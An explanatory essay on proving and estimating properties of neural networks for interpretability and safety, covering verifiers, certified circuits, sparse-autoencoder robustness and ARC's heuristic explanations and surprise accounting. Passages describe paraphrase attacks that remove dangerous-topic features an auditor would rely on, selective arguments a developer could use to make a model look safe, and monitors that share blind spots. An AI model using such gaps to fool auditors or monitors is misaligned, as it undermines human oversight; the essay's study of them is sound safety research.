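Nobody has shown that useful bounds on large language models have no short proofs. By ARC's reasoning, showing this would be hard because it would mean proving that a model contains no structure a proof could exploit. Better provers therefore make ARC's pessimism less certain than it was in 2024, but they don't remove the reason for it.

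### How a verifier handles a set of inputs

The separate field of neural network verification has long worked with narrower claims. A typical claim is that the network gives the same label to a photograph and to every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. There are far too many versions to test one by one, so a verifier passes the whole set through the network at once.

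The crudest method keeps a range for each neuron and ignores how neurons are related, as in the example with y₁ and y₂. Better methods keep those relations. A zonotope, for example, describes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared numbers β₁, β₂, …, each between −1 and 1. In the example, y₁ = β₁ + β₂ and y₂ = β₁ − β₂. Their sum is 2β₁, so its computed range, −2 to 2, is exact.

The ReLUs bring slack back. If a neuron's sum z is always positive or always negative on the set, then ReLU(z) is simply z or 0. But if z can be anything from −1 to 3, the verifier has to enclose a bent line between two straight ones:

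¾z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ¾z + ¾.

The verifier can then write ReLU(z) as ¾z + ⅜ + ⅜β, with a new β for this neuron. A layer with 1,000 undecided neurons adds 1,000 of these error terms, and the verifier has to allow for their worst possible combination.

If the final bound is too weak, the verifier can split the set into the inputs with z ≥ 0 and those with z < 0, so that the neuron causes no slack in either part. Repeating this is called branch and bound. It eventually settles the question, but 50 undecided neurons can lead to 2⁵⁰ parts, or about 10¹⁵. In practice, the verifier has a time limit and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

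Verification has made progress, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call it an open problem. One benchmark in the competition uses an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of the claims to be checked involve changing only one pixel. Another uses vision transformers that its designers reduced to two or three layers. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the claims about them allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

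Even a successful proof may describe a slightly idealised network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that the software running the network can affect whether an input very close to a boundary counts as a counterexample.

### Circuits with certificates

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to test circuits. An ordinary ablation test checks a circuit on a sample of inputs. Their method can instead certify that the circuit matches the full network everywhere in a region. It offers three kinds of guarantee:

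- **Input robustness.** For every input within ε of a chosen image, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ. Everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, which is zero in the experiments.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit runs on the chosen image itself, while the rest of the network takes any activations that some input within ε could produce. The output again stays within δ of the full network's.
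- **Minimality.** The circuit has no unnecessary parts, in one of several senses.

To test input robustness, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with the full network and tries removing one part at a time. It leaves a part out only if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit within 45 seconds of branch and bound.

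The experiments used four small vision networks. Each circuit had to work for a batch of three images and all slightly altered versions of them. The table compares these circuits with those the same search found when it checked only the three original images.

| Network's task | Parts in the network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Parts in certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
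|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Reading digits | About 30 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method requires. The sampled circuits often failed on changes too small to notice, but few extra parts were needed to prevent this. Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find. The percentages exclude the 1–5% of batches for which the verifier ran out of time.

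For patching robustness, circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed between 33% and 63% of the time. Certified circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes to find, and the one for recognising objects kept about 66 of the 72 filters on average, making it barely smaller than the full network. Circuits certified for input robustness also grew when the researchers enlarged the region. Doubling ε for the aircraft network raised the average circuit from 6.8 to 7.9 of its 8 filters.

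The minimality guarantees matter because removing parts one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose one part of a network outputs b and two others both output a, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The network answers 1 if an odd number of these outputs are 1. The two copies of a always cancel, so the answer is b. Removing any single part can change the answer, but removing both copies of a never does.

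Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this problem when a circuit has to satisfy both robustness conditions, the patching region includes the input region, and activations from different inputs can be mixed freely. The last condition is hard to meet because mixing activations from two images often gives a combination that no single image could produce.

A certificate doesn't show which of several accounts is right, either. In the earlier network with four hidden neurons, the two incompatible circuits each stay within ½ of the full network's output for all a and b between 0 and 1, so both would get the same input-robustness certificate at that tolerance. The certificates also cover only three images and their near-copies, which leaves out the untried inputs that matter most for safety.

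In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to GPT-2 small. They ask whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when every number that represents the text can change by up to ε. In the first layer, they certified this in 70% of cases, and an attack that searched for violations showed that the true figure was at most 73%. In the second layer, they certified 48% and the attack gave an upper bound of 78%, so the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to 30.

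Certification was harder still in a larger model. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, with ε halved, they certified 41% of samples, against an upper limit of 91% from the attack. Each sample took about 45 minutes, compared with 22 seconds in the smaller model.

The method distinguished between two duplicate token heads, which the account of the indirect object identification circuit groups together. For a very small ε, the researchers could certify that one head kept its main target in all 60 test prompts, but they could certify the other in only one. The changes they allowed were no more than about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantees don't cover replacing even one word. Beyond the first layer, they also relied on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, instead of the bound a strict proof would need.

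### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff tested how changes of wording affect sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five model families. In each sentence, they chose a word with several meanings and changed the text before it in three ways. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a medium change replaced all the content words, and for a major change a language model rewrote the sentence. They recorded the model's activations at the chosen word for each version and enclosed them in a box, which sets a range for each entry of the activation vector. They then used an attack to search the box for the activations that changed the features most.

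They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the attack by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. An overlap of 1 means the lists are identical, and two lists that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor change, average over layers | Major change, average over layers | Major change, worst layer |
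|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
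| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.05 means that about 2 of the 20 features survived. An auditor who relied on the feature labels could then reach a different conclusion about a request with the same meaning. In one example, a sentence asks how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment. The attack, which was allowed to make changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", removed all four biological features from the top eight in Gemma 2 2B.

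However, the attack can use any point in the box, even if no sentence produces those activations. The figures therefore show how fragile the features are near real paraphrases, but a typical paraphrase may change them less.

Even high overlap wouldn't be enough, because a replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1 and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound δ, the largest error in any entry of the replacement network's output over the whole box. For a transcoder, the verifier passes the box through the original MLP and the transcoder side by side and bounds the difference between their outputs. The attack finds a lower bound on δ, and the verifier proves an upper bound.

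In GPT-2, they found a substantial gap at every layer. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the certified limit was typically below 1, about the size of the changes the attack caused in the model's own activations. In later layers, the gap grew until, in their view, the features arguably could no longer be interpreted meaningfully. Slack in the verifier can't fully explain this growth, because the errors the attack found also grew.

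Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible errors reduced the certified limit by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with about 14 active features on an unchanged sentence instead of 74, but it copied such sentences slightly less well.

Even after the 90% improvement from retraining, the median limit was still about 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 either side of the original activations. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes of a fixed size instead, the limit improved by between 40% and 70% for the three larger sizes. For the smallest, which extended 0.01 either side, it almost tripled. Retraining had reduced the autoencoder's errors further from the original sentence but made it less accurate close to that sentence.

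Even after retraining, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features stay in the top 20 throughout the box. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model computes something different, a faithful replacement network should show different features. But the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%, so the model's fragility may not fully explain the result. The proof also assumes that all the competing features can reach their highest values at once, which may be impossible, so more features may stay in the top 20 than it can guarantee.

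The guarantees don't yet extend from the wording of a sentence to the end of the network. Ladner and Althoff built the box at each layer from sampled activations, because pushing all the paraphrases through the earlier layers gave sets too large to be useful. A paraphrase they didn't sample could therefore produce activations outside the box. They propose to verify each block of the model separately, then show that every output from one block falls inside the next block's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

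They suggest more computation, larger boxes or retraining parts of the model to close this gap. Retraining may be the most promising, given how much it helped the autoencoder, but the guarantee would then apply to the retrained model rather than the one people wanted to understand. A certified replacement network could also lack a feature for some dangerous behaviour, and an auditor reading its features would then miss that behaviour.

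## Heuristic explanations: precise but open to revision

A proof about a network has to allow for every harmful pattern its leftover terms might contain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes assuming that these terms have no pattern until somebody finds one, and calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. In the earlier example with 10,000 leftover terms, this means presuming that their signs are unrelated and expecting a total of about 1, whereas a proof had to allow for 100. If somebody later shows that the signs line up on certain inputs, the estimate for those inputs changes.

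### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the default assumption behind such arguments. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we estimate

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

For quantities, the rule is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Anyone who shows that X and Y are related can overturn the estimate.

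Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and a later neuron fires only when both are active. Knowing nothing else, we estimate that the later neuron fires on ½ × ½ = ¼ of inputs. Then we learn that the first two neurons' weights are negatives of each other. One neuron computes ReLU(z) and the other ReLU(−z), so they are never active together, and we revise the estimate to 0. If their weights had been identical, we would have revised it to ½.

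Number theorists often reason this way. One of the paper's examples asks whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, with b no larger than a. The left side is then between a³ and 2a³. Of the a³ whole numbers in that range, a have the form a³ + b³, and about 0.26a are cubes. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of solutions for a given a is

a × 0.26a / a³ = 0.26/a.

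The sum of this over all a grows without limit, though very slowly, so the estimate is that a solution exists with probability 1. There should be about three solutions with a up to a million. In fact there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

The reason is that the estimate left out a relation between solutions. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

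Most revisions are smaller. For fourth powers, the first estimate of the chance that any solution exists was 2.8%. It fell to 2.3% after a check of one small case, and to 1.4% once Christiano, Neyman and Xu accounted for the fact that multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution. Two further corrections raised it to 1.7% and then 2.2%.

A heuristic probability therefore covers only the uncertainty that remains if the presumed independence is right. It leaves out the chance that somebody will find a relation nobody has noticed, so even an estimate of 100% can be wrong.

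### What a heuristic estimator would do

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would do this kind of reasoning for any formula. It takes a formal expression Y for the number we want and a formal argument π, and returns an estimate, written G(Y | π). For a network, Y might express its average accuracy, and π might list pairs of neurons whose activations are correlated. Like a proof checker, the estimator works with the argument it is given and doesn't search for one.

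Christiano and colleagues give a small example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If the estimator is then given a calculation showing that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once all 20 digits have been calculated, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

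This example also shows how a heuristic estimate differs from the alternatives. The first four digits are 5, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 19. From these alone:

- A proof can establish only that the sum is between 19 and 163, since each of the other 16 digits could be 0 or 9.
- A heuristic estimator returns 19 + 16 × 4.5 = 91.
- Somebody who treats the four digits as a sample takes their average, 4.75, and estimates 20 × 4.75 = 95.
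- An informal account might say that the digits look random, so the sum should be middling, and leave readers to decide what number that means.

The difference between 91 and 95 is small here but matters in principle. The sampler's estimate relies on the uncalculated digits resembling the four known ones. The heuristic estimator adjusts its estimate only for what the four digits contribute directly, and bases the rest on the definition of the problem. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the first kind of reasoning inductive and the second deductive, but admit that they can't define the distinction formally.

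They accept that sampling can be more reliable than deduction. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, they regard that as more convincing evidence that it usually outputs 1 than any heuristic argument, because someone making a heuristic argument could overlook a relation that changes the result. But the samples don't explain why the circuit outputs 1, since someone could scramble it so thoroughly that nobody could understand it and still get the same result.

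ARC wants to explain a model's behavior as well as estimate it numerically. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling person. That prediction might be based on a smiling person being in the room or on somebody tampering with the camera. An argument that follows the mechanism behind the prediction could in principle tell the two cases apart. Sampling is also infeasible for very small probabilities. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while for many circuits a heuristic argument could do it with exponentially less work.

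### Properties that are hard to combine

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so that G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π). This is called linearity.
3. If somebody has proved that X is at least 0, they can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. This is respect for proofs.
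4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has a precise definition of "irrelevant" or of "a reason to think". Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties.

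A simple candidate shows how an estimator can fail. It takes proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments and returns the midpoint between the best upper bound and the best lower bound. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so the estimate is ½ instead of ¼. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also ½ each. Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so the products add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

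ARC's best candidate in 2022, cumulant propagation, tracks correlations among intermediate values and treats any it doesn't track as zero. It has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is 0.9, and so is the correlation between Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the correlation between X and Z. Multiplying out the square (X − 2Y + Z)² gives an average of

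1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × corr(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 × corr(X, Z).

Assuming that X and Z are unrelated gives an estimate of −1.2 for a square, which can't be negative. X and Z are both closely tied to Y, so a better default for their correlation than zero is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42.

For pairs of quantities like these, known methods can find a consistent default with a moderate amount of computation. For relations among six quantities, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no method that avoids an exponential amount. Replacing every impossible negative estimate with 0 would take little computation, but the estimates would no longer add up, and the information that went into them would be lost.

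Christiano and colleagues describe an algorithm from Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that achieves another combination, linearity and respect for proofs, on circuits of logic gates. However, its estimates change when it receives arguments that contain no useful information, so it lacks the fourth property. These results suggest that linearity and respect for proofs are too weak to single out a sensible estimator, but they do not prove that the six properties are incompatible.

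### Errors that nobody could predict

The 2024 paper looks for a further property. Its starting point is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was too low, it should have returned a higher one. In the example with the digits, the estimate before any calculation is 90. Asked what the estimate will be after somebody calculates the first digit, the estimator should also answer 90, even though the figure will in fact be 90.5. In general, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

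G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimate of another quantity not help predict the error either.

These properties are appealing but hard to use. An algorithm could satisfy them with a special rule that recognises questions about its own output and returns the required answer, without being any better at estimating anything else. The equations also refer to the estimator's own code, so they don't specify what it should return on simple problems, which a designer needs to know.

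They therefore tried an outside test called accuracy, which requires the errors to average zero over a large collection of similar problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. One test case was the permanent of a grid of numbers. To calculate it, you choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. No known method computes it efficiently for large grids.

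A grid's permanent can be estimated quickly from its row totals, its column totals or the total of the whole grid. Each estimate assumes a different kind of independence. Regression can combine the three into one that is accurate on average. But for a three-by-three grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0, the whole-grid estimate is slightly positive, and the combined estimate is negative, which is impossible for the permanent of a grid with no negative entries. Christiano and colleagues found a more natural way to combine the estimates for such grids, by multiplying two and dividing by the third, but the result isn't accurate on average.

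They also had no principled way to choose the set of problems to average over. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute, and they had no other satisfactory property to propose. How to combine arguments therefore remains a serious open problem, because an account of a large network would have to combine a great many of them.

### Selected arguments

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Ruling this out would be a natural requirement, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave it off their list because no estimator could meet it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate further from the true value.

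This can happen by chance or on purpose. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, 500 of them +1 and 500 of them −1. Someone who presents calculations of only the positive terms raises the estimate from 0 to 500. Every calculation is correct, and none of them justifies changing the estimator's default of 0 for each remaining term. Similarly, a developer who wanted a model to look safe could report only the correlations between neurons that lower the estimated risk.

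A debate between two sides doesn't reliably solve this. Suppose a sum has 100 terms worth +2 and 200 worth −1, so it equals 0. If one side presents 50 positive terms and the other presents 50 negative ones, the estimate is 100 − 50 = 50, because each positive term moves it twice as far as a negative one. The 2022 paper constructs infinite sums for which the result of such a debate grows forever although the true value is finite. Even a proved bound may not help. One quantity must be between −1 and 1, but well-chosen arguments can push its estimate back and forth between those two ends indefinitely.

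Proofs don't have this weakness, since a new proved bound never makes the old ones worse, whoever supplies it. To correct for selection, an estimator would have to account for how someone chose the arguments, which goes beyond what G(Y | π) is meant to do. Christiano, Neyman and Xu think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities, such as these sums. If it affected arbitrary quantities, they say, it would cast doubt on the whole project.

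Christiano and colleagues consider two responses. The estimator could recognise selected arguments itself, or it could accept them and a separate measure of quality could give them a lower score. For the second, they suggest surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for each computation it presents. A list of 500 positive terms would then receive a large penalty, and a short argument that explained the whole sum would score better. They acknowledge that a selected argument could still mislead the estimator. Surprise accounting would help people who are honestly searching for good arguments, but not those who have to rely on somebody else's.

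### A hard case: the Liouville function

The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. Let L(N) be the sum of λ(1) through λ(N). If the signs behaved like independent coin flips, L(N) would typically be about √N in size. For N = 1,000, √N is about 32, and the actual sum is −14.

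The signs are not independent, because λ(mn) = λ(m)λ(n) means that the values at the primes determine all the others. Coin flips therefore need not be a good guide, and they fail for a very similar function, whose sign comes from counting only the prime factors that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The same argument predicts a sum of about √N, or 1,000 for the first million terms, but the sum never exceeds 13 for N up to a million. Among numbers that aren't multiples of 3, the sign is + for a remainder of 1 and − for a remainder of 2, so the signs alternate and almost completely cancel. Somebody who noticed this would revise the estimate at once, but the coin-flip argument doesn't reveal it.

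Generalising from examples is risky too. From N = 2 onwards, L(N) stays at or below zero for more than 900 million terms, and in 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that it never becomes positive. The coin-flip heuristic correctly predicts that it eventually does, which first happens at N = 906,150,257. However, such a long run without a positive sum suggests that the heuristic leaves out some real structure.

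Proving that no hidden pattern makes L(N) much larger than √N is a different task. It is equivalent to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that L(N) grows more slowly than N raised to any power above ½, such as 0.51. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found by working with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step.

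The heuristic estimate, which takes a few lines, already gave the right order of growth. The proof rules out any pattern strong enough to change it. The proof also counts against the more pessimistic readings of ARC's view, because it shows that mathematicians and AI can sometimes prove a lack of structure even in a famously difficult case. But as with the digits of π, a proof about one function doesn't establish anything about the leftovers in a particular network, which also change with each round of training.

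### An estimate for the largest-number network

ARC tested its approach on the small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, for which Gross and colleagues had proved bounds. A draft by Gabriel Wu, who was then visiting ARC, gives a heuristic explanation of the network's accuracy. According to ARC, the explanation very roughly follows the cubic proof, which checks inputs with at most three different numbers. Wu's explanation only approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound.

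The cubic proof's bound on accuracy was 95.3%, while the true average was 99.92%. ARC reports that Wu's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. Since both analyses use much the same understanding of the mechanism, this supports the claim that most of the gap comes from pessimistic assumptions about error terms, not from poor understanding.

It is weaker evidence that the estimates are reliable. An estimate, unlike a lower bound, can be too high. Anyone who knew that the network had trained successfully could have guessed an accuracy of over 99% without any explanation. A harder test would be to damage the network in ways that Wu's explanation doesn't mention and see whether the estimate falls along with the accuracy. Success on one attention head also doesn't show that independence is a good assumption in a network with many layers.

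### Estimates that fail where it matters

An estimate without a guarantee may be wrong in the cases that safety depends on. Serious failures often require several things to go wrong together, and the presumption of independence tends to make this look rare. If three monitors each miss 1% of dangerous outputs, independence implies that only one dangerous output in a million gets past all three. But they could all miss the same 1% if they share a blind spot.

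The same problem arises in the earlier model with 10,000 neurons, where tiny correlations raised the rate of complying with dangerous requests from about one in a billion to 28%. Without an argument about the correlations, a heuristic estimator would return one in a billion whether or not they were present. A few dozen tests would expose that mistake, but they wouldn't help if the true rate were one in a million, still a thousand times higher than the estimate.

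An example from the 2022 paper shows how an estimate can be good in general but wrong about rare events. Fifteen balls start at random positions in the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions at one metre per second. If we treat the balls as independent, each is almost equally likely to be in either half after 20 seconds. The chance that most of them are on the left is therefore very close to 50%, and their initial bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time.

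But all the balls might start out moving almost exactly parallel to the line that divides the table. If they are also far enough apart, they never collide, and they all stay on the left. The chance of this is tiny, but over time t it falls only as 1/t¹⁵, which is eventually much slower than exponential decay. After a long enough time, this arrangement accounts for most of the remaining bias. The independence assumption leaves it out by treating every pair of balls as having a fresh chance of colliding at each moment. The estimate of the remaining bias is therefore wrong by an enormous factor, though the estimate of 50% is still excellent.

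ARC replies that confidence should come from searching thoroughly for structure, not from assuming the worst about any structure that might exist. Once somebody points out the parallel motion, for example, the estimate can allow for it. The 2022 paper suggests a precise standard, under which an estimate is robust if some argument π keeps it close to the same value whatever other arguments an adversary adds. ARC also expects to have to build explanations while a model is training, so that the explanations can account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a special input triggers).

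Proof may be impossible for a large model, so heuristic explanations are a reasonable alternative. But they depend on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that striking patterns in mathematics always have a reason, and on people or algorithms being able to find that reason. Nobody has yet built a general estimator that meets the standard of robustness, and there is no agreed way to tell when a search has been thorough enough. A heuristic estimate that leaves out something important can look as precise as a correct one, whereas a proof with the same omission usually gives a visibly weak bound. If the estimate concerns failures too rare to sample, ordinary tests won't reveal the error.

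## Measuring an explanation in bits of surprise

Surprise accounting, ARC's proposal for grading heuristic explanations, measures how much of the behaviour would still look like a coincidence to someone who knew the explanation.

Surprise has a numerical meaning here. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten heads in a row carry 10, and an event that is certain carries 0. Alignment Research Center adds up two amounts:

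total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term increases with every detail in the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those details. A lower total is better. The terms correspond to a proof's length and tightness, but both are in bits, so adding them makes sense.

An early version of this measure appears in the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues imagine a circuit with n yes-or-no inputs that always outputs 1. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs proves this, and they accept the proof as a valid explanation, but a bad one, because it leaves open why each of the 2ⁿ checks happened to succeed. Their rough formula penalized an argument for every step. They thought this was too crude, because some steps follow from earlier ones and so are not surprising.

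### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with 8 inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit has a top and a bottom half, which receive the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some of the wires have NOT gates, in no obvious pattern, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

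| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, we treat the 256 outputs as separate coin flips. The probability that they all come up TRUE is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the surprise is 256 bits.

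Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it was equally likely to be an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are independent coin flips. The surprise of each TRUE therefore falls to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits. Although this observation proves nothing about the circuit's outputs, it removes more than half of the surprise.

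The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate also form a pair, which makes 15 pairs. In the 8 pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other 7, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have broken this pattern, so each adds one bit, and the explanation's surprise is now 1 + 15 = 16 bits.

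As a result, the first gates in the bottom half receive the exact opposite of what their counterparts receive, a correlation of −1. If one gate in a matching pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposite too. If both are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. We haven't looked at the types yet, so both cases are equally likely, and the correlation halves with each layer: −0.5, −0.25, and finally −0.125 at the last OR gate. The chance that both of that gate's inputs are FALSE is then

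¼ × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875,

and the chance of TRUE is 0.78125. The surprise left is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.

The 15 observations therefore take 15 bits to state and remove only 15.08 bits of surprise. The net reduction is small because the unexplained gates destroy most of the correlation before it reaches the end.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This observation takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and NOT (A OR B) is the same as (NOT A) AND (NOT B), so each pair turns opposite inputs into opposite outputs. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR always outputs TRUE. No surprise is left, and the total is 16 + 7 = 23 bits.

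Without the NOT pattern, the gate pattern would have added 7 bits to the explanation and removed no surprise, for a total of 1 + 7 + 106.25 = 114.25. Once we know about the final OR, no single pair of wires or gates removes enough surprise to make up for the 1 bit it adds. A search that added one pair at a time, and kept it only if the total fell, would therefore stop at 107.25 and never find the explanation with a total of 23. This could matter in practice, because ARC hopes to find explanations of networks automatically, by adjusting the free parameters of a generic explanation until the total surprise is as low as possible. ARC proposes to use gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters together but isn't guaranteed to avoid getting stuck in this way.

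### When an explanation is complete

ARC judges whether there could be a better explanation than the 23-bit one by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Picking the best of 2ᵏ random candidates takes k bits of optimisation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, using De Morgan's laws to make the bottom half its opposite, and joining the two with an OR. A circuit with random gates and random NOTs would meet the same 23 conditions about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) attempts. The total surprise matches the optimisation, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless the random half happens to contain a pattern.

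*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the same rule to define "full understanding" of a trained network. For a network with ten weights, ARC considers an account of about 40 bits plausibly complete. The rule does not require a neat mechanism. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

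Memorised facts are a more common case. Suppose a network has learned 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 16 possible answers. Guessing one answer correctly carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprise, so getting all of them right carries 4,000. A lookup table of every answer takes 4,000 bits to write down and leaves no surprise, so the total is no better than with no explanation. By ARC's rule, the table is still good enough, because training also had to supply about 4,000 bits of optimisation to get the answers right.

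Now suppose that 950 of the answers follow a rule, and that describing how the network applies it takes 300 bits. Each of the 50 exceptions takes about 10 bits to identify the fact and 4 bits to give the answer. The total is about 300 + 50 × 14 = 1,000 bits, so the lookup table is no longer the best explanation.

Yip and colleagues are stricter about such tables, calling a description of an MLP by its output on every input a null interpretation, which provides no understanding of how the MLP works. Under surprise accounting, the table also makes no progress, since its total is the same as with no explanation. The two views differ on whether the table leaves anything out. A researcher who wants to know where the weights store a fact, or how to edit it, won't find the answer in a complete table of outputs.

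### Comparison with minimum description length

Statisticians have long used a similar sum to choose between models. The minimum description length principle favours the model that allows the shortest description of some data, including the description of the model itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, write the two-part version as

L(θ) + log₂(1/Q(data | θ)),

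where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parameters θ, and Q is the probability that the model gives to the data. The Bayesian information criterion, which ARC calls very similar to total surprise, approximates the first term by ½k log₂ n for a model with k parameters and n data points.

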